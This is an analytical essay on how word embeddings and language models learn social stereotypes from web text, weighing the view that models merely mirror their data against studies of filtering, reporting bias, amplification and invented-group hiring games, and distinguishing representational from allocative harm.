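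In the 2017 study, the gender associations of occupation words in Common Crawl vectors had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in those occupations in 2015. The vectors therefore reflected the present as much as the past. The correlation can't date the associations precisely, however, because the share of women in most jobs changes slowly, and associations that were ten years old would probably have matched well too. The argument also doesn't depend entirely on the associations being out of date, since a current association between carpentry and men did not help a woman who worked as a carpenter in 2015.

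Recent pages can also contain very old ideas. *A World Full of Stereotypes?* reports that stereotypes from eighteenth-century society still appear in current German and French word vectors. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* found that, in vectors trained on the *New York Times* from 2015, the words closest to "gay" included "couples", while those closest to "homosexual" included "bestiality". The associations a system uses may therefore depend on which of two near-synonyms a person types.

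### Whose conceptions they are

*Chronologic* (2026) cautions that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour, and that a model of texts may not model the minds of the people who wrote them. Garg and colleagues make much the same point about the books from 1910 in their study.

C4 illustrates Baack's warning that Common Crawl does not represent the whole web. Dodge and colleagues traced 51.3% of a sample of 175,000 C4 pages to computers in the United States. For every 1,000 pages hosted there, they found 34 hosted in India and fewer than one in Nigeria, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many websites use foreign data centres, so hosting is a poor guide to where an author lives, but foreign hosting seems unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

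Filtering then removed some groups' writing at much higher rates than others'. C4's makers dropped every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues used a classifier to estimate each page's dialect and found that the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the pages that remained.

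Much of what the list removed was harmless. Only 31% of the excluded pages fell into groups of largely sexual content, and others dealt with medicine, science or law. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including some about same-sex marriage. A filter like this can remove what members of a group write about themselves while keeping what other people write about them.

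The choice of publisher matters too, because text collected at the same time can contain several different conceptions of the same people. Dodge and colleagues gave a model trained on C4 294,000 questions about pairs of people from different ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model's answers favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab" more than most of the 15 ethnicities tested. In C4, which came from a single crawl, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". This gap of 7.5 points narrowed to 4.5 in *New York Times* articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles. The researchers caution that they did not show the text caused the model's answers.

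Common Crawl's decisions about which pages to collect can also change the text that models learn from. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examined three training sets built from crawls made since 2013 and found that their vocabulary, grammar and topics shifted over time. In 2017, the number of websites doubled in one set and tripled in the other two. That same year, Common Crawl started adding pages within two links of the million most popular sites. Someone who compared models trained on crawls from before and after that change could mistake the effects of a wider crawl for a change in society.

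Comparisons between languages also raise a problem for the idea that stereotypes are left over from the past. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applied WEAT to vectors from 75 languages in Common Crawl, using stereotypes about careers, maths and science. These stereotypes were stronger in richer and more individualistic countries. If economic development gradually weakened them, one would expect the opposite. The result should be treated with some caution because the researchers translated English word lists into the other languages, and grammatical gender makes WEAT harder to apply in many of them.

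### Stereotypes that cross borders

A multilingual model learns all its languages in one set of parameters, so a stereotype common in one language could affect its output in another. *SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset that makes this easier to study. Native and fluent speakers of 16 languages wrote down stereotypes they knew, translated them into the other languages, and marked where people recognised them. The dataset covers 304 stereotypes and 37 regions. One stereotype from a Hindi contributor, "kids are pure at heart", was recognised in more than 30 of the regions. Stereotypes about gender were by far the most widely shared.

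Each stereotype comes with at least one near-identical sentence about a different group. To test a model, the researchers take the words that the two sentences share at the start, B, and compare how probable the model finds the parts that differ, S for the stereotype and C for the contrast:

score = (1/|S|) × log P(S|B) − (1/|C|) × log P(C|B)

Dividing by the number of tokens in S and C keeps longer phrases from scoring lower just because of their length. Suppose a model gives "girls" a probability of 0.30 and "boys" 0.20 after "Nail polish is for". If each word is one token, the score is −1.20 − (−1.61), or about 0.41. A positive score means the model favours the stereotype.

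In tests on the Qwen2 and Llama 3 models, which are now old, the highest average score for gender stereotypes was 0.43, from the largest Qwen2 model on Chinese sentences about women and girls. Scores differed between models, languages and kinds of stereotype.

Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that stereotypes spread between languages but leave measuring this to future work. Researchers could use their regional labels to check whether a model favours a stereotype in a language whose speakers don't recognise it. An imported stereotype could still be current where it came from. The problem would then be that a model had applied one society's ideas to another's people, which the argument from the past doesn't cover.

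### Frequency and time

The second premise follows from how pre-training works, because the cross-entropy formula has no term for a sentence's date. Suppose writers in 2005, 2015 and 2025 each produced 1,000 sentences beginning "The doctor said that", and the next word was "she" in 200, 350 and 500 of them, respectively. A model that cannot tell the years apart minimizes its loss by giving "she" a probability of 1,050/3,000, or 35%, which is the 2015 rate.

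Repeated pages move the estimate further toward the past. If the training set contains each 2005 sentence three times and each 2015 sentence twice, the probability falls to 1,800/6,000, or 30%.

Real training sets contain repetition of this kind. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested language models on monthly versions of 5,000 Wikipedia articles to see which versions each model predicted best. The training data for one model, RedPajama, included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best predicted versions from around the middle of 2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were older versions, many of them from Common Crawl. New crawls collect old pages again, and the software that removes duplicates often misses copies with small differences.

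Models can use dates when they have them, though. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) examined which verb tense 13 pre-trained models preferred after phrases such as "In 2021 there". On average, the year a model treated as the present was within about ten months of the end of its training data. This is good evidence against the idea that models simply treat the past as the present. But a model that identifies the present correctly may still complete "The doctor said that" in ways typical of several earlier years, because the phrase doesn't indicate when the doctor spoke.

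### Low bridges and released models

For the third premise, Caliskan and colleagues borrowed a comparison from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In his 1980 account, the New York planner Robert Moses had bridges over Long Island's parkways built too low for buses, which kept many poor and Black people away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but the comparison does not depend on Moses's motives, because a low bridge keeps buses out long after its builder has died, even if nobody who maintains it is prejudiced.

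The draft notes that developers often switch learning off when a product goes into use, and that people may then stop examining its decisions. Bender, Gebru and colleagues later used the term "value-lock" for a related danger in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They feared that technology built on language models would entrench an older, less inclusive understanding of people while social movements were trying to change it.

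But developers regularly replace language models, whereas a bridge stands for decades. Researchers are also looking for cheaper ways to keep a model current than retraining it from scratch. *TiC-LM* (2025) divides Common Crawl text from May 2013 to July 2024 into 114 dated portions for testing such methods. The draft itself mentions that software can make errors more explicit and easier to monitor than they are in human decisions, if outsiders can inspect the software.

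Retraining helps only to the extent that the new text differs from the old. New crawls still include old pages and lack some recent writing. Cheng and colleagues note that Common Crawl removed *New York Times* articles from recent crawls over copyright concerns and stopped collecting them. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) found that restrictions on the use of web text for AI were increasing. A newer crawl may therefore contain less professional journalism than an older one.

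Some of the newer text on the web was also produced with earlier models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. After correcting for errors by AI detectors, they estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 27.5% on the least connected websites and 11.6% on the most connected.

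Older models therefore help shape newer ones, and can do so even after their developers have withdrawn them. It is less clear whether they pass on their stereotypes. Visokay and colleagues measured how much AI text there was but did not examine how it portrayed people. Post-training may have made some of that text more careful than earlier human writing.

Post-training can update a model's conceptions faster than changes in the web would. The clearest support comes from researchers who wanted to prevent this. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, pre-trained a model on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They rejected the standard method of teaching a model to follow instructions, which is to train it on answers from present-day people or models, because it would have brought in modern information, language and perspectives. Instead, they built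 the answers from pre-1913 documents, using only words from the source passage and a short list of grammatical words.

Even then, they could not rule out some influence from later social values. If modern post-training so easily disturbs a model's 1913 outlook, it can presumably update a 2015 outlook too. It is less clear how deep the change goes. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) argues that safety training has changed the form of gender discrimination in successive GPT models without reducing it.

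### Habit and explicit decision

The fourth premise comes mainly from Bryson, who uses the example of women's careers. She argues that people decided through open negotiation that women should have careers, and did not have to rely on what had been true before. A system that learned only from earlier behaviour would have had little reason to predict this decision and could not have made it.

Bryson concludes that an AI system may need two kinds of learning, as people do. It would first learn the regularities of language and the world implicitly, most of which are useful, and then be taught explicitly what society currently accepts. She points out that phone keyboards already do this in a simple way. They predict the next word from what people usually write, but they never complete certain words, because a wrong guess would be offensive.

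Caliskan and colleagues similarly compare models with children, who absorb associations from language but are also taught and see how other people behave. Narayanan likewise prefers to leave biases in the learned language and add an explicit way to decide which are acceptable.

The premise is too strong as stated. Text contains explicit decisions as well as habits, including anti-discrimination laws, so a model trained only on text can state the rule that employers should ignore gender. But pre-training gives that rule no special weight in the model's next prediction. If most writers agreed with the rule and still wrote "he" for an unknown surgeon, a model would achieve the lowest training loss by doing the same.

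However, few people use a model in that state. Developers add post-training and often written instructions, which together supply much of the explicit half that Bryson wanted. The resemblance is only partial, because the keyboard's makers can read and change its list of forbidden words, which is separate from its predictions, while post-training leaves no such list.

A list of forbidden words would not be enough. It can stop a keyboard from suggesting a slur, but it can't ban "he", which everyone needs. The problem with suggesting "he" after "The doctor said that" is the inference that the doctor is a man, so somebody has to write a rule about the inference itself, such as not guessing a person's gender from their job. Caliskan and colleagues warn that ideas of prejudice differ between cultures and keep changing, so these rules can also go out of date. A developer who decided in 2016 that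 software should offer both "he" and "she" would have corrected an old habit, but some users would now ask why "they" was missing.

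## The view that models only mirror their data

A rule against guessing a person's gender from their job looks odd if the guess is usually right. Most American nurses are women, so a model that links "nurse" with "she" has apparently learned something true. People who hold the reflection view see nothing to correct here. The model has reported how people write, and anyone who dislikes the report should complain to the writers. To conclude that a learned stereotype is neutral, the view needs four premises:

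1. The algorithm adds nothing. It neither invents associations nor strengthens the ones it finds.
2. The associations are true to the text. Someone who went through the same pages by hand would find the same patterns.
3. The text is true to society.
4. A true report is neutral.

The first two premises show only that a stereotype came from the writers, not from the software. Someone could accept both and still think the software should not repeat it.

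### Who holds which premise

The first two appear almost word for word in the comments under Narayanan's 2016 CITP post, *Language necessarily contains human biases*. One reader suspected that any prejudice in the vectors came from the people who had built them. Another replied that the algorithm leaves researchers little room for their own preconceptions, and that the vectors "faithfully reflect" the biased way people write on the internet. Bryson answered, "Exactly." When *Science* published the study, Princeton University also wrote that machines can be "reflections of their creators", though it added "in potentially problematic ways".

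Some psychologists defend the third premise. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) summarises a long dispute over whether common stereotypes are accurate. One side argues that a stereotype would not have spread so widely if it captured nothing real about a group. The person who told Bryson that her study had proved prejudices true was relying on this premise.

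The researchers who did most to establish the first two premises reject the fourth. Narayanan writes in his post that the researchers mean "bias" in a "morally neutral sense", but he is explaining the word rather than defending the premise. In the same post, he calls some biases prejudices and asks for a separate check on whether a system acts on them.

A weaker version of the reflection view holds that models merely mirror their training data and that cleaner data would solve the problem. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes this as a "common reply" to findings of bias. Anyone who gives this reply has dropped the fourth premise, because there would be no reason to remove a harmless stereotype from the data.

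### What a faithful record is good for

Garg and colleagues could trace a century of stereotypes only because their word vectors contained them. If someone had edited the 1910 vectors to move "barbaric" away from Asian surnames, the vectors would have become a biased record of how Americans then wrote about Asian people, and historians would have lost that evidence.

Bolukbasi and colleagues are best known for trying to remove gender bias from embeddings, but in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) they also suggest using embeddings to study it. An embedding could reveal implicit gender associations in a large body of text, much as the Implicit Association Test does for people, whose results often differ from the attitudes they report. Guilbeault and colleagues similarly use nine language models as evidence about what people write online.

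Models' biases can also closely track changes in their training text. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports that language models given further training on tweets by US partisans took on the biases of those tweets, as the first two premises would predict.

Bryson finds the harmless results more exciting than the offensive ones. An embedding built only from text places insects near unpleasant words, so a system can apparently learn what people find disgusting from word patterns alone. She thinks this finding probably deserved its own *Science* paper. Translation and search software need this kind of information, and removing every evaluative association would remove it along with the prejudice.

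### Usage, belief and fact

Web text might be a good guide to how people write, what they think or how things are, without being a good guide to all three. A model could likewise match one of these without matching the others.

Bryson's counterexample, the left hand, shows that word usage, people's beliefs and the facts can all differ. The Romans thought the left side was bad, and English vocabulary preserves some of that history, since "right" also means "correct" and "sinister" is Latin for "left". GloVe has one vector for every sense of "right", so it would probably place the word close to "good" even if nobody writing on the web had been thinking about hands. That vector would accurately reflect usage, but it would be a poor guide to what Europeans now believe about their hands and an even worse guide to what hands are actually like.

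According to IAT researchers, African Americans share the bias that European Americans show on the race test. Bryson argues that this doesn't make African Americans unpleasant, just as the hand result doesn't make the left hand bad. She guesses that the names of people who dominate a culture become associated with pleasant things.

This sits awkwardly beside her suggestion that stereotypes may just be real regularities that society has decided to change. That describes nurses fairly well, but the left hand was never bad, so no such regularity existed. Different stereotypes can evidently be true to different things:

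| Association | Usage | Belief | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses are women | Matches | Matches | True of most US nurses |
| The left hand is bad | Matches | Hardly anyone believes it | False |
| Women at work are younger than men | Matches | Matches | False in the US |
| Murder is more common than breathing | Matches | Nobody believes it | False |

The third row comes from a study in *Nature* by Guilbeault and colleagues. They chose age because stereotypes about it can be checked against records. According to the US census, women and men in the workforce have had similar age distributions since 2009. Over the past decade, occupations with more women have had neither younger nor older workforces.

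The researchers then scored 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chief of staff", for how male and how old they were in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model. Categories that scored as more male also scored as older, with a correlation of 0.87, and eight other models showed the same pattern. People made a similar mistake in an experiment with 459 Americans. In the control group, participants who thought an occupation was mostly female guessed that its workers were 2.15 years younger on average.

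Here usage and belief match each other but not the census. Seniority may explain part of the correlation in the models, since the old and male end of the scale includes "chairman of the board" and the young and female end includes "intern". The learned associations also partly predicted the real ages of women and men in different jobs, so they contained some fact as well as distortion. Even so, a model could have copied its text perfectly in this case and still misinformed people about women at work.

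Garg and colleagues found something similar for occupations, where the vectors followed people's opinions about a job more closely than they followed the share of women in it. The third premise is therefore weaker than the correlation of 0.90 between Common Crawl vectors and employment figures suggests, since jobs are among the few subjects where word usage, belief and fact mostly agree.

Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) write in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that a model may mirror mainly what is on the web, and that the web may mirror society badly, or mirror it well "but not the best aspects of it". They mention hate speech, conspiracy theories and fake news. The computer scientist Hal Daumé commented under Narayanan's post that the web is very different from speech, which is how most people learn a language. Baack and others have shown that Common Crawl also leaves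 out much of the web.

### The habit of leaving out the obvious

Text would misrepresent the world even if everyone wrote honestly and without prejudice, because people seldom write down what their readers already know. Researchers call this reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured it in 2013 with a Google dataset based on about a trillion words of web text from around 2006:

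| More often in text | Count | Less often in text | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "murdered" | 2,843,529 | "breathed" | 725,034 |
| "was late" | 368,922 | "was on time" | 23,997 |
| Plane crashes | 603,933 | Motorcycle crashes | 269,158 |
| "won the race" | 66,011 | "lost the race" | 10,430 |

In the United States in 2006, there were 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes. Most races have more losers than winners. A program that estimated how common things are by counting how often text mentions them would get these comparisons wrong, even if every sentence it counted were true.

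Gordon and Van Durme attribute much of this to the norms of conversation. Speakers try to be informative, so they mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. They also report what they and their readers care about, so news of a forest fire will mention the people who died but probably not the chipmunks. The researchers add that different kinds of writing distort the world differently, since a sports page and a business newspaper leave out different things.

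Cyc, an old AI project that built a database of common-sense knowledge largely entered by hand, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it had information only about famous people from that time. A model could go wrong about a social group in the same way. If newspapers wrote about a neighbourhood mostly when someone committed a crime there, the text would link its residents with crime even if very few of them were criminals.

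Reporting bias doesn't always determine what a model learns, though. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers mention a nurse's gender when it is unexpected. Counting only such phrases would suggest that nursing is a man's job and that "nurse" is a more male word than "quarterback". Yet in the embedding, "nurse" is closer to the female words.

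Gordon and Van Durme suggest that this can happen because writers seldom state obvious facts but often take them for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs. Pronouns convey gender in the same way. A writer who would never bother to state that a nurse was a woman will still write "the nurse took off her gloves". Suppose a text contains 20 mentions of "male nurse", five of "female nurse" and 900 sentences in which a nurse is "she" or "her". The phrases alone would link nurses with men, but the pronouns link them much more strongly with women.

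An embedding also learns from sentences that attack a stereotype. Harald Korneliussen, another reader of Narayanan's post, worried that text complaining about the association between men and programming would strengthen that association in any embedding trained on it. He was probably right about methods such as GloVe, which use only the words that occur near each other. A current language model predicts from the whole passage and can distinguish a claim from a denial.

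The simplest mistakes are also less of a problem now. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) credits large collections of common-sense statements with overcoming the "people murder" problem in language models, then studies reporting bias in image-text data. But people had to notice that the obvious facts were missing before they could supply them. Few people would write a collection of statements such as "this group seldom commits crimes", so reporting bias may last longer in stereotypes than in facts about breathing.

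### Whether the algorithm adds anything

Testing the first premise requires measuring an association twice, once in the training text and once in what the system produces. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a simple score for this, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2017:

b(word, man) = c(word, man) / (c(word, man) + c(word, woman))

Here c(word, man) is the number of times a word occurs with men. If "nurse" occurs with men 10 times and with women 90 times in the training text, b is 0.10. If the system's output has two male nurses for every 98 female ones, b is 0.02 and the system has amplified the association. If b stays at 0.10, the system has copied it. Software that always picks the likelier pronoun will reduce b to zero in this example, even when the model has learned the proportions exactly.

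Most claims about amplification don't come from a test like this. Guilbeault and colleagues say that algorithms amplify the bias linking women with youth, but they compare language models with the census, not with the text the models were trained on. That text could already have contained the full age gap. Their findings count against the third premise but don't settle the first.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared text and vectors directly and found that, on average, word2vec strengthened the stereotypes in Wikipedia. The effect varied by word. "Housekeeper" leaned female by 0.132 in the text and 0.927 in the vectors, but "doctor", which also leaned female in the text, became more neutral, going from 0.135 to 0.059.

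The increase was larger for words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", than for stereotyped ones. The algorithm strengthens gender associations that many different contexts support, whether they come from definitions or social habits, so it has no special tendency to exaggerate sexism.

A defender of the first premise could reply that those indirect contexts are also in the text. In an example from Bolukbasi and colleagues, occupations differ in how close they are to "softball" or "football". Neither word is about gender, but the difference between them carries information about it. Perhaps an embedding that picks up such clues only reflects the text more thoroughly than a count of direct pairings would.

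This defence works if "adds nothing" means that everything in the vectors can be derived from the text, but that is true of anything an algorithm computes from text, including an exaggeration. If the premise means that associations keep their strength, as most people would expect of a mirror, the Wikipedia results show that it is false for word2vec.

The question is harder for chat models because web text is only the first thing they learn from. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examines OLMo 3, whose developers released the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. Most of the 15 occupations studied appear mainly with men in the example answers used to teach the model to follow instructions. A stereotype in the finished model could therefore come from the web, from these examples or from later stages, so saying that a model mirrors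 its data leaves open which data it mirrors and who chose them.

### Three objections to the mirror

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue against the idea that models merely mirror their training data. They say that models exaggerate human biases and develop biases not found in the data, and that many biases are growing with each generation of models.

They cite five works as evidence of exaggeration, but only one, the study by Hofmann and colleagues of prejudice against African American dialect, concerns stereotypes triggered by text. The other four deal with judgements of faces, cognitive dissonance, moral decisions and computer-generated images. Those four may show that AI systems exaggerate human errors in general, but they don't show how a stereotype changes between web text and a chatbot's output.

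According to Marin-Llobet and colleagues, the stereotypes in the dialect study were more negative than anything people today willingly say. The result is alarming, but it compares models with what people are willing to say, not with what is on the web. Common Crawl deliberately keeps hate speech, and people who write anonymously may be harsher than people who answer a psychologist's questions, so a model that copied the web exactly could easily express more negative stereotypes than survey respondents do.

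In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) suggest that scientific papers about a reasoning bias can also become "self-fulfilling prophecies", because models imitate the behaviour that the papers describe. They ran four studies of economic biases in ChatGPT-4o and Qwen. The models showed social proof, the tendency to follow what other people do, even when the prompt described behaviour that clearly gave no information about what people preferred. The studies did not test stereotypes about groups, but Korneliussen had much the same worry about texts on male programmers.

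The second argument, about new biases, has better support. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite two works for it. One found that language models favor text written by language models over text written by people, a preference that involves no stereotype of a social group. The other does concern social groups, and its design almost completely rules out the training text as the source of the bias.

### Stereotypes about invented groups

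In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city whose residents come from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one person from each village applies for a job, and the player picks one of them. The player then learns whether the hire succeeded and earns a point if it did.

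The jobs fall into four classes, according to how warm and how competent people expect the workers to be. People expect doctors to be high on both, janitors low on both, lawyers competent but cold, and childcare aides warm but incompetent. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

The main measure is a stratification index, which shows how far each group ends up in particular classes of job. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread:

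SI = H(even spread) − average of H(each group's jobs)

With four classes, an even spread has an entropy of 2 bits. If all the Tufas become doctors or teachers, their entropy is 0 and their score is 2. If half go into one class and half into another, their score is 1. The researchers average the scores over the four groups and then over 30 games for each model and type of prompt.

| Who chose | Stratification index |
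|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 |
| Leading models, on average | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs per game, and ten jobs rarely divide evenly among four classes. People scored far higher. After a Tufa succeeded as a doctor, people tended to hire Tufas as doctors again, and they later rated some groups as more competent or caring than others. Most of the models divided the groups even more sharply than people did.

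Nobody had written anything about Tufas for the models to learn. The names might still have influenced the models, or a model might have favoured whichever group came first in the list. To check, Wu and colleagues measured how much each group's jobs varied from one game to the next, on a scale where 0 means no variation. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so a group that supplied the doctors in one game often supplied the janitors in another. This is good evidence that the early results in each game produced most of the pattern.

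Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. When it answered directly, it scored only 0.30 on this measure, the lowest of any model, but had one of the highest stratification scores. Some of its sorting may therefore have come from the names or their order. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it scored 0.61.

The game also gives players no reason to vary their choices. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success, so any strategy earns 36 points on average. When Wu and colleagues lowered the chance of success to 10%, the models tried more alternatives and most of them sorted the groups less. With more realistic odds, which varied by job from 6% to 87%, GPT-4o's index was 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first, both well above the level for random choice.

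Real employers know more about applicants than which village they come from. In a version of the game about finding cities for refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Most models chose almost at random once they had age and education, but the index stayed at around 0.6 for Gemini and Claude.

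The models may have learned a human habit of generalising from a few cases from their training text, as a defender of the reflection view could argue, but they applied it to groups that no text described, and more strongly than people do. The claim that AI systems only repeat the stereotypes in their data is false for a system that makes a series of decisions and receives the results. Wu and colleagues did not test what happens to an existing stereotype during pre-training, so their experiment does not rule out the narrower claim that pre-training copies the stereotypes in web text.

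### Whether newer models are worse

Marin-Llobet and colleagues' third argument is that many biases grow from one model generation to the next. In the hiring game, newer and larger models did sort the groups more sharply in every family Wu and colleagues tested. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times Claude 3 Haiku's when both answered directly.

That comparison is weaker evidence of the older model's fairness than it seems. If Sonnet 4 scored 1.79, Haiku must have scored below 0.23, which is slightly more even than random choice. Haiku may not have used the results of its earlier hires. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past outcomes and so settle on a pattern sooner.

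The trend also depends on the test. Newer models do better on BBQ, a set of single questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. Marin-Llobet and colleagues attribute such results to later training, which they say teaches models to give unbiased answers but leaves the hidden associations in place. Other audits of AI decisions have found bias in different directions, and *FairFund-Bench* (2026) lists several in which models favoured women and ethnic minorities.

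Models could still be only mirroring their data even if bias grows with model size. A larger model usually predicts its training text better, so it should also reproduce the stereotypes in that text more exactly. If a large model shows a stronger stereotype than a small one, it might be reflecting the text more accurately. Only a comparison with the training text could settle this, and the companies that make the leading models don't publish that text.

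### From a true report to a neutral one

Even if a model passed all these tests, and its associations matched both the text and the world, the fourth premise would still need its own argument, because people rarely use a model to find out how often two words occur together.

"Nine nurses in ten are women" is true of nurses in general. But if a system uses the same association to choose a pronoun for a particular nurse, it will be wrong for one nurse in ten, because the statistic can't settle an individual's gender. Narayanan's proposal to leave the association in place but control how a system acts on it relies on the difference between these two uses.

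In a more practical case, Guilbeault and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o mini, to write 34,560 CVs for people in 54 occupations. They used 16 male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. On average, the women in the CVs were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience.

A historian could use those gaps as evidence of how people write about women. But a woman who asked a model for a draft CV might not notice that it showed slightly less experience than a draft for a man with the same job. The association could match the training text exactly in both cases.

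Reports can also change the beliefs they describe. Guilbeault and colleagues tested this with pictures in the same experiment with 459 Americans. One group searched Google Images for pictures of people in various occupations, while the control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Both groups then estimated the average age of people in each occupation. Participants who had chosen a picture of a woman guessed ages 1.75 years lower than the control group, and those who had chosen a picture of a man guessed ages 0.64 years higher. The pictures lowered the estimates for women's jobs even compared with control participants who already thought those jobs were mostly female.

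## When a learned stereotype becomes a harm

Repeating a stereotype, getting a fact wrong, giving offence and doing harm are four different things, though one sentence can do them all. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), defined harm as a setback to someone's interests, such as health, income or reputation. He treated offence separately, because an insult can be unpleasant without leaving anyone worse off. The word "bias" originally implied neither harm nor offence. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, trace it to an old word for a slant, which came into English through the game of bowls, where an unevenly weighted ball rolls in a curve.

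| Case | Learned leaning | Mistake | Offence | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model links insects with unpleasant words | Yes | No | No | No |
| A model gives the wrong birth year for a long-dead poet | No | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot tells a nurse a stale joke about nurses | Yes | No | Yes | Hardly any |
| A screening system marks down a woman's CV and she never hears why | Yes | Perhaps | No | Yes |

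The woman in the last row loses most, and she has no chance to take offence because she never learns what happened.

People can also wrong someone without harming them. Suppose an employer throws away an application because of the name on it, but had already cancelled the job. The applicant has lost nothing, but most people would say the employer wronged her. The harm view covers both harms and wrongs, which is one reason its supporters and critics often argue about different things.

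### Who decides that a bias is harmful

In the 2016 draft of the WEAT study, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe prejudice as a kind of bias "identifiable only by its negative consequences". They conclude that no algorithm can remove prejudice on its own, because recognising it takes knowledge of a society and its unresolved ethical problems.

Their own results support part of this. The effect sizes for flowers and insects and for the two groups of names were similar, and they don't show that one result is harmless and the other is not. But "only" goes too far, because the employer who threw away the application acted from prejudice even though nothing came of it. If harm required consequences, a developer also couldn't object to a CV filter until it had turned people away.

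*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveys 146 papers on bias in language software and argues that analysing bias is always partly a value judgment, since it means deciding which behaviour is good and which is harmful. Many of the papers never explained that decision. About a third gave no moral reason for their work, and often discussed only how well a system performed.

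Researchers had also used the label "racial bias" for quite different complaints. One was that word vectors place African American names near unpleasant words, which concerns how text portrays people. Another was that filters rate tweets in African American English as more offensive than other tweets, which penalises people for how they write. Someone could reasonably worry about one and not the other.

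The earlier survey doesn't seem to have had much effect. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers from ten years of leading conferences and found that 155 never gave a working definition of bias beyond a mathematical one. Ninety-four of those 155 papers had appeared in the previous five years.

Calling a stereotype "neutral" is a value judgment too, though defenders of the reflection view might accuse their critics of relying on unstated values. Anyone who says that a stereotype in a CV filter is neutral has decided that nobody has a good complaint against it, which can't be determined from the text it came from.

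### Representational and allocative harm

Most researchers divide the harms of these systems into two kinds. Blodgett and colleagues attribute the distinction to 2017 work by Barocas and others and by Kate Crawford. An allocative harm occurs when a system distributes credit, jobs or other resources and opportunities unfairly between groups. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists.

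Ghosh and Wilson cite work that further divides representational harm into stereotyping, disparagement, dehumanisation, erasure and poorer service. The use of a word list that removed 42% of the African American English pages from C4 is a plausible case of erasure, though it involved no insult.

Allocative harm is in principle easier to establish, because researchers can count interviews or loans. But in the survey by Blodgett and colleagues, 30 papers gave allocative harm as a motivation and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. About 16% named a stereotype and then a more distant allocative harm, typically an effect on CV screening that they did not test.

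Blodgett and colleagues respond that representational harm should count in its own right. People pass on beliefs about groups through language, and the labels they use can mark a group as lower in rank. That is why campaigners have, for example, asked Americans to stop calling immigrants "illegal".

This shows that people care how others describe them, which suggests they have a stake in it, but it doesn't show how much damage any particular description does. Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment with Google Images is better evidence on that, because the pictures changed people's guesses about workers' ages. But the guesses shifted by less than two years, and the researchers measured the shift in the same session. A shift that small could matter a good deal when repeated over millions of searches, or it could wear off within a day.

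### The nurse at the party

Resnik's three true statements about nurses show that truth alone can't separate acceptable inferences from unacceptable ones.

| Statement | True by definition? | Acceptable for guessing who is a nurse? |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses work in health care | Yes | Yes |
| Nurses tend to wear blue at work | No | Yes |
| Nurses will probably wear a dress to a formal event | No | In many settings, no |

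Resnik qualifies the claim with "in many settings," and this matters. A shop could use the same statistic to stock extra dresses before a nurses' ball, and nobody would mind. The objection is to using it to guess a particular woman's occupation.

That guess is also much less accurate than it sounds. If nine of the 100 women at a party and one of the 100 men are nurses, then nine in ten of the nurses are women, as the stereotype suggests. A guest who assumes that a woman there is a nurse is nine times as likely to be right as one who assumes it of a man, but will still be wrong 91 times in 100.

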